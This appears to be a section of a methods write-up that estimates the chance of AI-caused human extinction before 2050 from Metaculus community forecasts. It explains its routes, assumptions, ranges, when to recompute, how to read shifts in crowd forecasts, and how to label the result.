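| Target wording | Will AI cause human extinction before 1 January 2050? Yes if the last human dies before then and this would have been extremely unlikely without AI. Misuse counts. |
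| Sources and dates | Metaculus community predictions, 28 October to November 2025, with each question's value and number of forecasters. Ranges for two inputs from August 2025. |
| Bridging assumptions | Half of existential risk is extinction; 22% of AI near-extinctions leave no survivors; 80% of falls below 5,000 do; 67% of extinctions before 2100 come before 2050; 60% of AGI extinctions come in the decade of arrival; 80% chance of AGI before 2050; 1% risk without it. |
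| Result | About 1% (Routes A and B) and about 13% (Route C), not pooled. |
| Range | 0.3–1.6% (A), 0.01–6% (B), 1.8–26% (C), from varying the inputs together. |
| What would change it | A good forecast of how many existential catastrophes kill everyone; the means of the extinction questions as well as their medians; large moves in AGI dates. |

Whole percentages are enough for the result, since 12.8% suggests more precision than guessed inputs can support. The "what would change it" line should also be modest about how much near-term events could change the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, even the best near-term questions were expected to do little to narrow the gap between the two sides' forecasts.

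Many people will repeat only the headline, so it should include the outcome, the deadline and the date of the sources. The intended use should appear next to it, because a number calculated for a foundation's budget can easily end up in a parliamentary debate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, but objects to governments restricting people's freedom based on them.

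### When to recompute

Six months is a reasonable limit between calculations because the subject moves fast. The forecaster should recompute sooner if a source resolves, changes its criteria, or changes by more than a quarter of its value. Routes A and B multiply probabilities, so if the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 35% to 26%, Route B also falls by about a quarter. If someone publishes a well-supported forecast for the target question itself, that forecast should replace the derived answer, which then becomes a check on it.

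The AGI dates already need updating. By early December 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system had moved to 15 April 2030. The quartiles from the middle of 2026 were March 2028 and October 2036. If we use these dates and assume an 80% chance of arrival before 2040 and 88% before 2050, the probabilities for the three periods become 47%, 33% and 8%. With every other input at its central value, Route C's estimate rises from 12.9% to 16.4%. Route B's estimate falls slightly, from 0.42% to 0.39%, when AI's share of catastrophes is lowered to the 25% shown on Metaculus in June 2026. Both results mix old and new forecasts, so they show only the direction of the change. A proper update would also need new risk estimates for each arrival period.

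### A changed world or a changed crowd?

A crowd forecast can move because something happened or because different people are answering. The number of forecasters is a first clue to which. Between February and October 2025, the median on Barnett's question went from April 2030 to October 2033 while the crowd grew from 1,499 to about 1,800, so newcomers could explain part of the change. By December 2026 the median had moved all the way back, with only about a hundred more forecasters. That looks much more like existing users changing their minds. Forecasters elsewhere moved the same way, and Metaculus users list one of their forecasts, the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, among the key factors for the question.

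The Metaculus question about whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people is harder to interpret. The community prediction fell from a median of 68% with 226 forecasters to 57% with 230, and by October 2025 it was 30% with 304. Four new people could hardly move an ordinary median by 11 points, but the community prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, so a handful of active users might have caused that drop. Using the old 68% instead of 30% would raise Route B's central answer from 0.42% to 0.95%. Unless the forecaster can name something that made AI catastrophes look less deadly, it would be wise to give the older values some weight in the simulation.

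A stable forecast also needs checking, because it may mean only that nobody has looked at the question lately. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, noted that the median date for an AI catastrophe had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for over a year, perhaps partly because few people had made new predictions.

The clearest test is to ask the same people again, which a standing panel such as LEAP can do. If the panel's forecasts move in the same direction as Metaculus's, the evidence has probably changed. If only the Metaculus forecast moves, the more likely explanation is a change in who is forecasting there.

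### Why this is not "the Metaculus forecast"

The published inputs come from Metaculus, but the assumptions that determine the answer don't. Nobody on Metaculus forecast 1% or 13% for the target question, and three sets of assumptions produced three answers from the same site's forecasts. Different users also answered different questions, so a chain of their forecasts may not match the beliefs of any one group, a problem raised in the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*.

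The name "Metaculus prediction" would also be ambiguous, because Metaculus uses it for its forecasts weighted by track record, while all three routes use the community prediction. An accurate label would be "an estimate by [name], using Metaculus community predictions from autumn 2025 and the assumptions listed".
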